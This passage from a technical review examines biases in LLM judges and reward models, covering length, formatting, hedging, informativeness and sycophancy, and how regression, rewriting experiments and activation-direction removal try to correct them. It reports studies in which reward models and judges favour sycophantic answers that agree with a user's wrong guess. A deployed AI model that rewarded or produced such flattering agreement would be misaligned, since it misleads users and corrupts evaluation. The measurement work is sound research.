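A regression on length, headers and lists would miss that last pattern. If a model gained votes by complying with harmful requests, style control would attribute the gain to the model's underlying strength. Discovering preferences therefore makes it less likely that a proxy goes unlisted, but it does not determine which of those preferences should count as quality. That can depend on the context, since a joke may improve an answer on Reddit but spoil one about a medical diagnosis.

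### Agreement with votes as a defence

Researchers usually support the claim that a correction recovers quality by showing that the corrected scores agree better with human votes. Dubois and colleagues found that, across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The typical gap between a model's two ranks shrank from about four places to about two. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

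The Arena votes were themselves partly votes for length, however, and in early 2024 the site did not yet correct for it. A simple calculation shows what the improvement could mean. Suppose that voters give each model a score of $q + 0.2\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length of its answers and $q$ is everything else that voters respond to. The judge gives it $q + 0.6\,\ell$. If $q$ and $\ell$ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the two sets of scores correlate at

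$$\frac{1 + 0.6 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{(1+0.6^2)(1+0.2^2)}} = 0.94$$

Removing length from the judge's scores leaves $q$, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the votes. These invented weights reproduce the two published figures, although those figures are rank correlations.

In this example, removing length helps because the judge gives it more weight than the voters do. If the voters' weight is $h$, between 0 and 1, full removal improves agreement only when the judge's weight is above $2h/(1-h^2)$, which is slightly more than $2h$ when $h$ is small. Agreement would be perfect if the judge's weight were 0.2, so choosing the weight that maximizes agreement would preserve the voters' bias.

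The calculation doesn't require $q$ to be quality. If $q$ were confidence of tone, which voters and judge both happened to like, the correlation would still rise from 0.94 to 0.98, but the remainder would have no validity. In practice $q$ surely contains some quality, but we can't tell how much from the rise in agreement.

People and LLM judges often share biases. AlpacaEval originally had no length correction because its developers had found that people showed similar biases on their data. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, 2026) found that voters favoured answers with more citations even when the cited pages did not support the claims. If an LLM judge also favours answers with more citations, removing the effect of length will leave that shared error in place, and the error will count as agreement between the judge and the voters.

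A reward model can reach the same level of agreement by learning what voters like. Arena trained one on millions of its own votes up to the end of April 2026, then used it in place of voters to rate models released afterwards. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. They are useful for forecasting the leaderboard, but the training rewarded the model for reproducing voters' mistakes as much as their sound judgments.

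The evidence is less reassuring when quality is measured by something other than votes. The length-only rule that Frick and colleagues tested helped to predict votes but not verified correctness. Arena found a similar gap between votes and factual accuracy on a much larger scale. Its system extracted over two million checkable claims from about 170,000 comparisons, and search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer whose claims had the higher average probability won the comparison on accuracy. Models' accuracy ratings had only a weak positive correlation with their ratings from votes, and Arena described the two signals as "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters ranked highest did worse as accuracy received more weight.

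Accuracy is only one part of quality, so a low correlation between the two ratings does not mean that votes are mostly error. An answer that makes no claims cannot lose a comparison on accuracy, however unhelpful it is, and voters are right to mark it down. Arena's analysis also used the votes without style features. A more direct test of style control would be to compute the ratings from the audited comparisons with and without the correction and see which version agrees better with the accuracy ratings.

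## Regressions with a measure of quality

With human ratings or verified labels for the scored answers, an analyst can estimate the validity of the proxy part, $a$, and of the residual part, $b$, instead of assuming them. No published study appears to report the full set of lens statistics ($r$, $R_s$, $R_e$, $G$ and $C$) for an LLM judge or reward model that scores answer quality. But several studies from 2025 and 2026 include a criterion in the regression, and one gives enough detail to calculate both validities.

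### Length once the human rating is known

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested whether LLM judges favour their own answers. Nine language models answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 answers on six dimensions, such as completeness and factual correctness. Then, acting as judges, the nine models rated the same answers. The regression predicts a judge's score from the human score and from whether the judge, or a model from the same family, wrote the answer.

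A judge might rate its own answers highly because they are better, so the regression includes the human score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rated their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. The effect was comparable to a score difference of 0.02, enough to affect a comparison between those two models, because average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1. Length and formatting features don't identify who wrote an answer, so most of this preference would end up in the residual.

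As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues added each answer's length, relative to the other answers to the same prompt, to the regression. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, overall and on every dimension, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

If length has no weight of its own, the judge's scores correlate with length only through the human ratings, and removing length can only lower the judge's agreement with those ratings. For example, if a judge's scores correlate at 0.45 with the human ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.30 with length, then $R_s$ is 0.45 × 0.30, or about 0.14, and removing length lowers the validity from 0.45 to 0.41.

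Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, went further and found that judges reward length less than people do. Their method, Bridge, describes a judge's underlying score as

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \dots$$

where $Z_{\text{human}}$ is the underlying human preference and the $X$s are features of the answer. A positive $\gamma$ means that the judge values a feature more than people do, and a negative one that it values the feature less. To estimate the weights, Bridge first derives $Z_{\text{judge}}$ from the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible verdict. When there are only two verdicts, it is the log-odds of one of them. A logistic regression then predicts the human ratings from $Z_{\text{judge}}$ and the features.

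Maia Polo and colleagues used about 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench, a benchmark with detailed rubrics, and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They began with 47 features and merged the strongly correlated ones. All six judges undervalued length in both data sets, with weights between −0.39 and −0.83 on BigGen Bench and between −0.54 and −2.05 on the Arena data. On the Arena data, the judges also undervalued creativity and engagement (−0.32 to −1.27) and overvalued bold text (0.25 to 0.77). No difference was statistically significant for technical questions, though that sample was smaller.

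A correction based on these weights would give longer answers extra credit, the opposite of what AlpacaEval's correction does. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, showed the same pattern. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because Dubois and colleagues compared whole models, while Bridge compares individual answers.

The direction of the regression may be another reason. Suppose that a judge's scores and the human ratings each correlate at 0.3 with length and at 0.5 with each other, so that neither side favours length more than the other. If we predict the judge's scores from the human ratings and length, length gets a weight of 0.16, which makes the judge seem to over-reward it. Swapping the judge's scores and the human ratings gives length the same weight, but now the humans seem to over-reward it. Length gets this weight because each side's scores predict the other's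 imperfectly, and length explains some of the remaining variation.

Bridge predicts the human ratings, so error in the judges' scores could make the weights on length negative even if judges and people liked length equally. Averaging over hundreds of answers per model removes most of that error, which may be why the pattern does not appear in comparisons of whole models. The result for bold text is harder to explain this way. Bold text was, if anything, associated with winning votes, so error in the judges' scores would have made its weight negative too. *Play Favorites* predicts the judges' scores, so error in the human ratings should have given length a positive weight. Length had almost no weight, which suggests that the judges had little extra liking for it, or that the human raters liked it at least as much.

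Most of the gain from Bridge came from rescaling. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, the corrected probabilities matched human ratings better than the judges' raw probabilities did. Adding the features improved the fit further in both data sets but noticeably improved accuracy only on the Arena data. Rescaling changes how confident or lenient a judge is but largely preserves its ranking of answers, so it adds little validity.

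### What a judge's explanation contains

LLM judges often write an explanation before giving a score, which may contain information that the score leaves out. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) tested this by predicting human scores from the judge's original score and an embedding of its explanation. They used two small judges, Prometheus and Llama 3.1 8B, and two sets of human ratings.

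| Judge and data | Squared error, before and after | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, summaries | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Llama, summaries | 4.70 → 2.70 | 0.28 → 0.23 |
| Prometheus, chatbot answers | 2.23 → 1.43 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
| Llama, chatbot answers | 2.19 → 1.37 | 0.22 → 0.29 |

The squared error fell sharply everywhere, but a regression can achieve this just by correcting the scores' average and spread, which doesn't change their correlation with quality. The explanations added some validity for chatbot answers but none for summaries.

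The explanations added much more on Offset Bias, a data set that pairs a good answer with a fluent one containing a serious flaw. Choosing the answer that Prometheus scored higher was right 65% of the time, and the regression on its two explanations and scores was right 78% of the time. For Llama, accuracy rose from 62% to 80%. The explanations evidently contained information about the flaws that was missing from the scores, much as the doctors in Einhorn's study coded features that predicted survival better than their own overall ratings did. But the flaws in this data set were planted, and the regression was trained on flaws of the same kind, so part of the gain may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. On a fourth data set, in which GPT-4 had ranked the answers, the same method raised accuracy from 62.5% to 71.1% for Prometheus but left Llama's almost unchanged, at about 64%. Even for Prometheus,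 the method did little better than asking the judge to compare the two answers directly, which was right 70.7% of the time.

### Where a judge's accuracy came from

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. Their proxy was informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanation, context or examples. GPT-4o, without seeing the image, decided which answer in each pair was more informative. They used human preferences as the measure of quality.

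People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. In the other 32% they preferred the less informative one, usually because the more informative answer made a false claim about the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of the first group and only 26.3% of the second. Its overall accuracy was 66.5%, slightly below the 68% it would have scored by always choosing the more informative answer. When Zou and colleagues discarded pairs until people preferred the less informative answer in half of those left, judges that had scored above 65% fell to around 55%.

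These percentages are enough to calculate the lens statistics for a regression with one feature if we count each verdict as +1 or −1 and assume that the order of the two answers is random. The last column is for GPT-4o with BIRCH, a procedure in which the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into a reference and then compares each answer with that reference.

| | Misleading in 32% of pairs | Misleading in 50% of pairs | 32%, with BIRCH |
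|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 56% | 76% |
| $R_s$ | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Validity of the proxy part, $a$ | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Validity of the residual part, $b$ | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Validity of the verdict, $r$ | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Informativeness accounted for about two-thirds of the judge's validity in the original data. Changing the mix of pairs removed this contribution but left the residual's validity almost unchanged. The residual was therefore the more dependable part of the verdict, but it was weak. Discarding the proxy part in the original data would have lowered validity from 0.33 to 0.13. BIRCH worked by making the residual more valid and hardly changed the judge's reliance on informativeness.

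The residual was weak partly because the judges made little use of the image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one percentage point. Yet when asked the question directly, the same models often gave a correct answer that contradicted the one they had chosen as judges.

When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy in the two groups shrank from 59 to 45 points, so a length correction would not have solved the problem. GPT-4o also labelled informativeness, so its $R_s$ may be too high, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a gap of 41 points on the same data. A judge's real accuracy depends on how often richer answers are wrong among the answers it will have to judge, so neither mix of pairs measures it.

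The closest published work to a full lens analysis of language models is an appendix to a study by Laubrock, though it concerns judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a text, not judgements of quality. Laubrock regresses both the truth and the models' answers on 34 properties of short chat messages. Most of the post-trained models weighted these properties in the wrong direction, with $G$ between −0.49 and −0.61, although one reached +0.37. In a second analysis, the models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. After post-training, they took long, detailed reviews as truthful, although this cue had almost no validity (0.03), and ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid cue available (−0.33).

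### Are machine residuals noise?

Goldberg's case for discarding a clinician's residual relied on the residual being mostly random error. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its residual has no random error of this kind. An LLM judge usually generates its text partly at random, to a degree set by its temperature parameter, so its verdicts can change between runs.

Published measurements of this variation differ widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), agreement between three runs on a chatbot benchmark ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3, where 1 is perfect. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports 0.75 for single ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.94 for the average of five. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), agreement was 0.89 to 0.97 between runs of the same model but only 0.56 to 0.75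 between models and human raters, and the runs were too similar for averaging to help. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score in three runs at temperature zero, while agreement between two different judges was 0.63.

If 75% of the variance in a judge's scores repeats from run to run, averaging five runs raises the validity of the score by about 12%, for example from 0.45 to 0.50. The whole gain is in the residual part. With an $R_s$ of 0.5, $b$ rises by about 17% while $a$ stays the same. If 98% of the variance repeats, averaging even an unlimited number of runs raises validity by only 1%.

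Much of the variation comes from the temperature setting. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores to temperature, depending on the judge. Each judge's severity hardly changed with temperature, and the paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), doing so cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, probably because of small differences in how the provider's computers processed each request.

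Averaging leaves the judge's stable reaction to the answer under one particular prompt. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for specific claims, with the correct verdicts known in advance. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Random error would not be so lopsided or so concentrated. Cong and colleagues found that LLM judges and people mostly had large residuals on different summaries, with a correlation of only 0.28, which also suggests that LLM judges have quirks that people don't share.

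Zhu also explains that reliability coefficients from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on the judge. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.7%, one coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 as the spread in answer quality varied.

To dilute a judge's stable quirks, one has to vary the prompt or the judge. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, sets out the method, using simulated data. Several judges score every answer under several wordings of the instructions, with repeated runs of each combination. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. If the scores are averages over $n_P$ prompts, $n_J$ judges and $n_R$ runs, the error variance that affects the ranking of answers is

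$$\frac{\sigma^2_{P}}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{J}}{n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PJ}}{n_P\, n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{R}}{n_P\, n_J\, n_R}$$

The first two variances measure how much the judgment of which answers are better varies across prompts and across judges, the third measures variation specific to one combination of prompt and judge, and the last measures variation between runs. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, while adding judges shrinks all but the first. The formula has no term for a preference that all the judges share under every prompt, because the method counts it as part of the true score.

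Evidence on how much prompts matter is mixed. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges of AI agents' tool use. Changing the temperature moved one judge's alignment score by at most 0.6 points, but changing the prompt format could move alignment by more than 5 points. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources.

The residual of a modern LLM judge is largely repeatable at low temperature. This weakens Goldberg's reason for discarding the residual but does not show that it is valid, because a judge can make the same mistake consistently.

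### Estimating the validity of each part

An analyst with a labelled sample can measure both validities as follows.

1. Collect answers like those the evaluator will have to score, with several answers to each question and at least two independent quality ratings per answer. Fix the list of features in advance, and subtract each question's average from the scores, features and ratings.
2. Divide the questions into five or ten groups, called folds. Leave out one fold, fit the regression of score on features to the others, and use it to predict the scores in the fold left out. Repeat for every fold. The predictions form the proxy part, and the scores minus the predictions form the residual part.
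3. Correlate each part with the average quality rating. The two correlations are estimates of $a$ and $b$.
4. Correct for random error in the ratings. If single raters correlate at $\rho$ with each other, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. Divide both estimates by its square root.
5. Draw a new sample of questions with replacement, keeping all the answers to a question together, and repeat the regressions and corrections. Do this a thousand or more times. The middle 95% of the estimates gives an interval for each validity.

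Holding out folds matters most when the feature list is long. In Laubrock's analysis of 300 chat messages, the 34 text properties appeared to predict authorship with an $R_e$ of 0.56, but $R_e$ was only 0.40 on messages left out of the regression. The two parts may be slightly correlated on held-out data, so the lens model equation holds only approximately there. An analyst who wants the best weights can regress the ratings on both parts instead of relying on the ratio of $a$ to $b$.

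The correction for rating error can be large. In *Play Favorites*, the agreement coefficient between raters averaged 0.28 over the six dimensions. If this is taken at face value, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.54, and the correction raises a measured $b$ of 0.30 to 0.41. This may overcorrect. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, and the agreement coefficient is low partly because most answers received high ratings.

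The number of questions limits precision more than the number of answers does. Zhu's 180 usable answers came from only 13 questions, and the judge's error rate of 4.7% had a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.9%. It takes roughly 230 independent cases to distinguish a residual validity of 0.13, like GPT-4o's in the image study, from zero.

### When raters share the evaluator's proxies

None of these steps corrects a criterion that contains the same bias as the evaluator. Suppose that raters report true quality plus a bonus for length, $H = Q + hL$, where $Q$ and the length $L$ are both standardised. The residual part is uncorrelated with length, so the bonus raises only the proxy part's covariance with the ratings.

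Suppose length is the only feature on the list and has a true correlation of 0.10 with quality, while the residual part has a true validity of 0.30. If the raters' bonus for length is 0.3, the analyst will measure a validity of 0.37 for the proxy part and 0.28 for the residual part. The residual part will look less valid than the proxy part, although it is actually three times as valid.

If the shared proxy is missing from the feature list, the bias inflates the residual's apparent validity instead. Suppose a residual has no true validity but correlates at 0.5 with a confident tone, and raters give confident answers a bonus of 0.3. The residual will then appear to have a validity of 0.14.

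Correcting for rating error does not help in either case. Raters who all like long answers agree with each other, so a reliability coefficient counts their shared preference as real quality.

This limits what the disappearing length effect in *Play Favorites* can establish. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their regression assumes judges and humans share any preference for length or style. The effect may have disappeared because longer answers were better, or because padding impressed the judges and raters equally. They also tried replacing the human ratings with scores from LLM judges of other families, but those judges could easily have the same preference. Bridge has the same limitation, since its weights describe departures from human opinion, not from quality.

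On questions with checkable answers, the analyst can estimate $a$ twice, once against human ratings and once against verified correctness, and compare the estimates. Frick and colleagues' results for their length-only rule suggest that the two may differ greatly.

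## Rewriting experiments: changing one feature while quality is held fixed

A regression coefficient for length does not show what length itself does to a score. Suppose an evaluator's score $S$ depends on quality $Q$ and also directly on length $L$, and that longer answers tend to be better:

$$S = \gamma Q + \beta L, \qquad Q = \delta L + e$$

Here $e$ is the part of quality unrelated to length. A regression of the score on length alone gives a coefficient of $\beta + \gamma\delta$. Only $\beta$ is the causal effect of length, the change in the score when an answer gets longer and nothing else about it changes. The other term, $\gamma\delta$, is the difference in score due to the quality that tends to come with length.

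Rewriting experiments estimate $\beta$ without measuring quality. A language model writes a second version of each answer with one feature changed, the evaluator scores both versions, and the average difference in scores is the estimate. Quality cancels out as long as the rewrite doesn't change it.

A feature can correlate strongly with scores without affecting them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that length and style were the strongest visible correlates of the gap between two Gemma judges' scores on the same texts. An editor model then shortened the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps to about 69% of their length, keeping the technical claims and numbers. This hardly changed the gap (0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21). Removing hedges and emphasis also made no clear difference. Something correlated with length, rather than length itself, therefore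 caused the gap in these texts.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

A language model told to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. To show how this can distort results, they tested a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also corrected the typos and raised the reward to −5.6, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

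Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting the text a second time, returning the feature to its original state, and comparing the two rewrites. The twice-rewritten review starts with a vowel, has clean spelling and also scores −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Over many reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added. The estimates from a single rewrite and from a plain comparison of group averages both moved further from zero as the typos increased.

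The method gives the right average only if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. When Reber and colleagues applied it to several leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than they got by comparing long and short answers. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One reward model, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, had improved less than it appeared to in the simple comparison and may have begun to penalise complexity.

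The double rewrite cannot cancel a change that comes with the feature itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method with an instruction to make an answer longer and change nothing else. In one of their sample pairs, the longer version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. Shortening the sentence again would remove those details, so the measured effect of length would include the effect of the added information.

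Tighter instructions help hold quality fixed. For its concision rewrites, *VoirDire* tells the rewriting model to remove only redundancy and filler and keep every fact, number, name and claim, then accepts only pairs that meet limits on length and word overlap. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that an instruction such as "make it longer" can produce many different rewrites, so it doesn't define a single causal effect. The paper suggests comparing the measured effect with the effect of harmless edits, because an evaluator that reacts just as strongly to any rewording has shown no special sensitivity to the feature.

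### Correct answers, concise and verbose

*One Bias After Another* uses school mathematics, where an answer can get longer and stay correct. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution (about 171 words), an incorrect one (about 184 words), and a verbose version of the correct one (about 477 words). Five reward models scored all three. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the short or the verbose version.

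| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Verbose, after linear correction | Correlation of reward with length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.61 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.47 |
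| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.27 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, rewards verbosity. It does no better than chance when the solutions are of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when the correct solution is longer. A benchmark whose correct answers tended to be longer would therefore overstate the model's ability to identify correct solutions.

The four newer models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, penalise verbosity. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Part of the penalty could also come from clumsy or mistaken additions, since a fairly small model wrote the verbose versions.

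The last column of the table shows why a regression would have missed this. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, all five models give longer answers higher rewards. AllenAI's model has a correlation of 0.37 with length, even though it has the largest penalty for verbosity. This contradiction arises partly from pooling different questions. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction, the model's correlation is −0.06, but the correlations for the three Skywork models are still positive, between 0.07 and 0.13.

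### Removing a direction

The paper's correction works on a reward model's activations, the list of numbers that the network computes for a text just before it outputs the reward. The researchers average the activations for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, $p$, is a direction that stands for verbosity. For any new answer with activations $h$, they remove the component along that direction:

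$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In most reward models the reward is a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h$, so this step subtracts $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$ from the reward. The first factor measures how strongly the activations represent the answer as verbose, and the second measures how much the reward rises with verbosity. If a model penalises verbosity, the second factor is negative and the correction adds reward to long answers, so the same procedure can repair a bias either for or against verbosity.

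It closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models but did little for Skywork-Llama-8B. For DeBERTa, it closed the gap by reducing accuracy on verbose answers to chance. All of DeBERTa's apparent skill on these problems had come from length, and the rest of its score did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Hedging mattered as much as length. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers to questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Removing an uncertainty direction reduced the drop to below 2 points for every model.

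The correction also revealed a rough link, hidden by the bias, between Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confident wording and its ability to identify correct answers. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the model originally preferred the direct wording of a correct answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. After the correction, it preferred the direct wording 65% of the time when it could identify the answer and 34% of the time when it could not.

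All five models also favoured some positions in a list of options. DeBERTa preferred the last option, and its accuracy on school mathematics had a standard deviation of 28 points across positions. Removing the position directions cut this to 4 points, but the benefit for other models was smaller and less consistent.

The correction worked poorly for sycophancy. The researchers took questions that a reward model got right on its own and added a user's wrong guess to the prompt. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut this harmful agreement from 37% to 16% on one benchmark. But it also cut helpful agreement, on questions that the model got wrong by itself and the user got right, from 57% to 17%. Because users are sometimes right, the correction removed valid information along with the bias.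 With AllenAI's model on school mathematics, harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

The paper also classifies sensitivity to model style as something a linear correction cannot fix. It measures style by how probable a text is under one language model compared with a panel of others. Rewards correlated with this measure at about 0.1 on average and at up to 0.37 for a single pairing of reward model and language model. These correlations do not come from rewriting experiments, so texts typical of a particular model may simply have been better. The evidence that style resists correction is also weaker than the evidence for sycophancy. After one direction was removed, a linear classifier could barely detect style any more, and the result for length was similar.

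### Filler and missing content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests whether LLM judges reward padding and notice missing content. In 50 expansion pairs, a short answer of about 64 words is paired with a version of about 178 words that elaborates without adding facts. In 25 truncation pairs, a full answer of about 485 words is paired with roughly its first 40%. A judge that responds only to length should choose the longer text in both tests, while a judge that responds to completeness should choose it only in the truncation test.

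For each of three prompts, the table gives the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Expansion, plain prompt | Expansion, step-by-step reasoning | Expansion, reasoning and rubric | Chose the full answer over the truncated one (plain prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
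| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer whether or not it added new content. Their success on the truncation pairs is therefore little evidence that they can detect missing content, because a preference for length alone would have produced the same choices. GPT-4o and Claude showed no preference for length under the plain prompt, so their truncation results are evidence that they detected the missing content. More elaborate prompts pushed both of them towards longer answers, so the effect of length may depend on the combination of judge and prompt.

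With only 50 pairs, a score has to be above about 0.27 or below about -0.27 to be clearly different from zero, and none of Claude's are. In 16 of the pairs, the version that was supposed to be padded was shorter than the original.

The effect of formatting varied even more. Soumik's judges compared the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. On the same scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured Markdown by 0.76 and GPT-4o by only 0.10. Claude chose Markdown every time for mathematics but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

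*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tests its division of quality into desirability and information by prompting models to write different kinds of answer. GPT-4's answers repeated three times lost to the single copies. Answers full of broad, irrelevant detail also lost, although they held about as much information as ordinary ones by the paper's entropy measure. Answers that were longer without being more useful therefore did not win, at least with GPT-4 as the judge.

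Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised its win rate with both people and the judge. The table shows how often its answers under each of three prompts beat its ordinary answers.

| Prompt | Human evaluators | LLM judge | LLM judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The length-controlled rates are further from the human rates than the raw rates, as they were for all three prompts with Llama 3 and with Qwen 1.5. Dubois and colleagues found the opposite when they compared whole models: length control brought the rankings closer to human votes. Length control probably did worse here because asking for detail adds content that people value, and the correction discounts that content as if it were padding. The human evaluators may also have liked length for its own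 sake.

The effect of length is also nonlinear. When GPT-4 wrote to word limits, its win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913.

### Where evaluators and people differ

A causal effect of length on the score is a bias only if length doesn't affect people's judgments in the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had people, as well as four reward models and three LLM judges, evaluate their rewritten pairs. They varied five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), with 100 pairs for each feature and three human votes per pair.

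The reward models favored the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people favored it in only 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models favored lists at almost exactly the same rate as people, and favored sycophancy no more often than people did. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across all the features, the evaluators disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases.

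Because people and reward models responded to length in opposite directions, a regression on length alone would give $G = -1$ for these pairs. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, most ordinary votes went to the longer answer. Much of that advantage probably comes from the content of longer answers, since people disfavored length when a rewrite added words but little content. The raters also differed, and Bharadwaj and colleagues required theirs to justify each choice.

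### One coefficient, two remedies

Two invented evaluators show how much the causal effect matters to a correction. Both have a length coefficient of 0.3, with length and quality standardised.

| | Padding rewarded | Padding penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Score | $Q + 0.3L$ | $Q - 0.2L$ |
| Correlation of length with quality | 0 | 0.5 |
| Validity of the score | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Validity after subtracting $0.3L$ | 1.00 | 0.87 |

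For the evaluator that rewards padding, the whole length coefficient is bias, and subtracting the length term leaves only quality. For the one that penalises padding, the coefficient is positive only because longer answers are better, and subtracting the term turns a penalty of 0.2 into one of 0.5. The right correction would add $0.2L$ to the score, but a regression of score on length cannot identify it.

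AllenAI's reward model appears to be of the second kind. *One Bias After Another* applied the published length correction discussed earlier to all five models and had each choose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems. With AllenAI's model, the correction raised the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question from 0.03 to 0.15 and cut accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the verbosity direction instead left accuracy at 71.3%. With DeBERTa, which rewards length, removing the direction raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of these tests involved training a policy on the corrected scores.

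Training a reward model against a feature can overshoot in the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the worse of two answers had been rewritten to be longer, vaguer, more structured, more sycophantic or heavier in jargon. The reward models had favoured vagueness and jargon far more than people did, and the added examples reduced disagreement with people by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. Disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured far more than people did, although with so few pairs those increases could be chance.

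## Inside the evaluator: splitting a score by its internal features

Regressions and rewriting experiments both start from features a researcher has thought of, such as length or hedging. Another approach splits the score by the intermediate values the evaluator computes. For a reward model this split can be exact, because the last step in computing the score is a weighted sum.

### A reward as a sum

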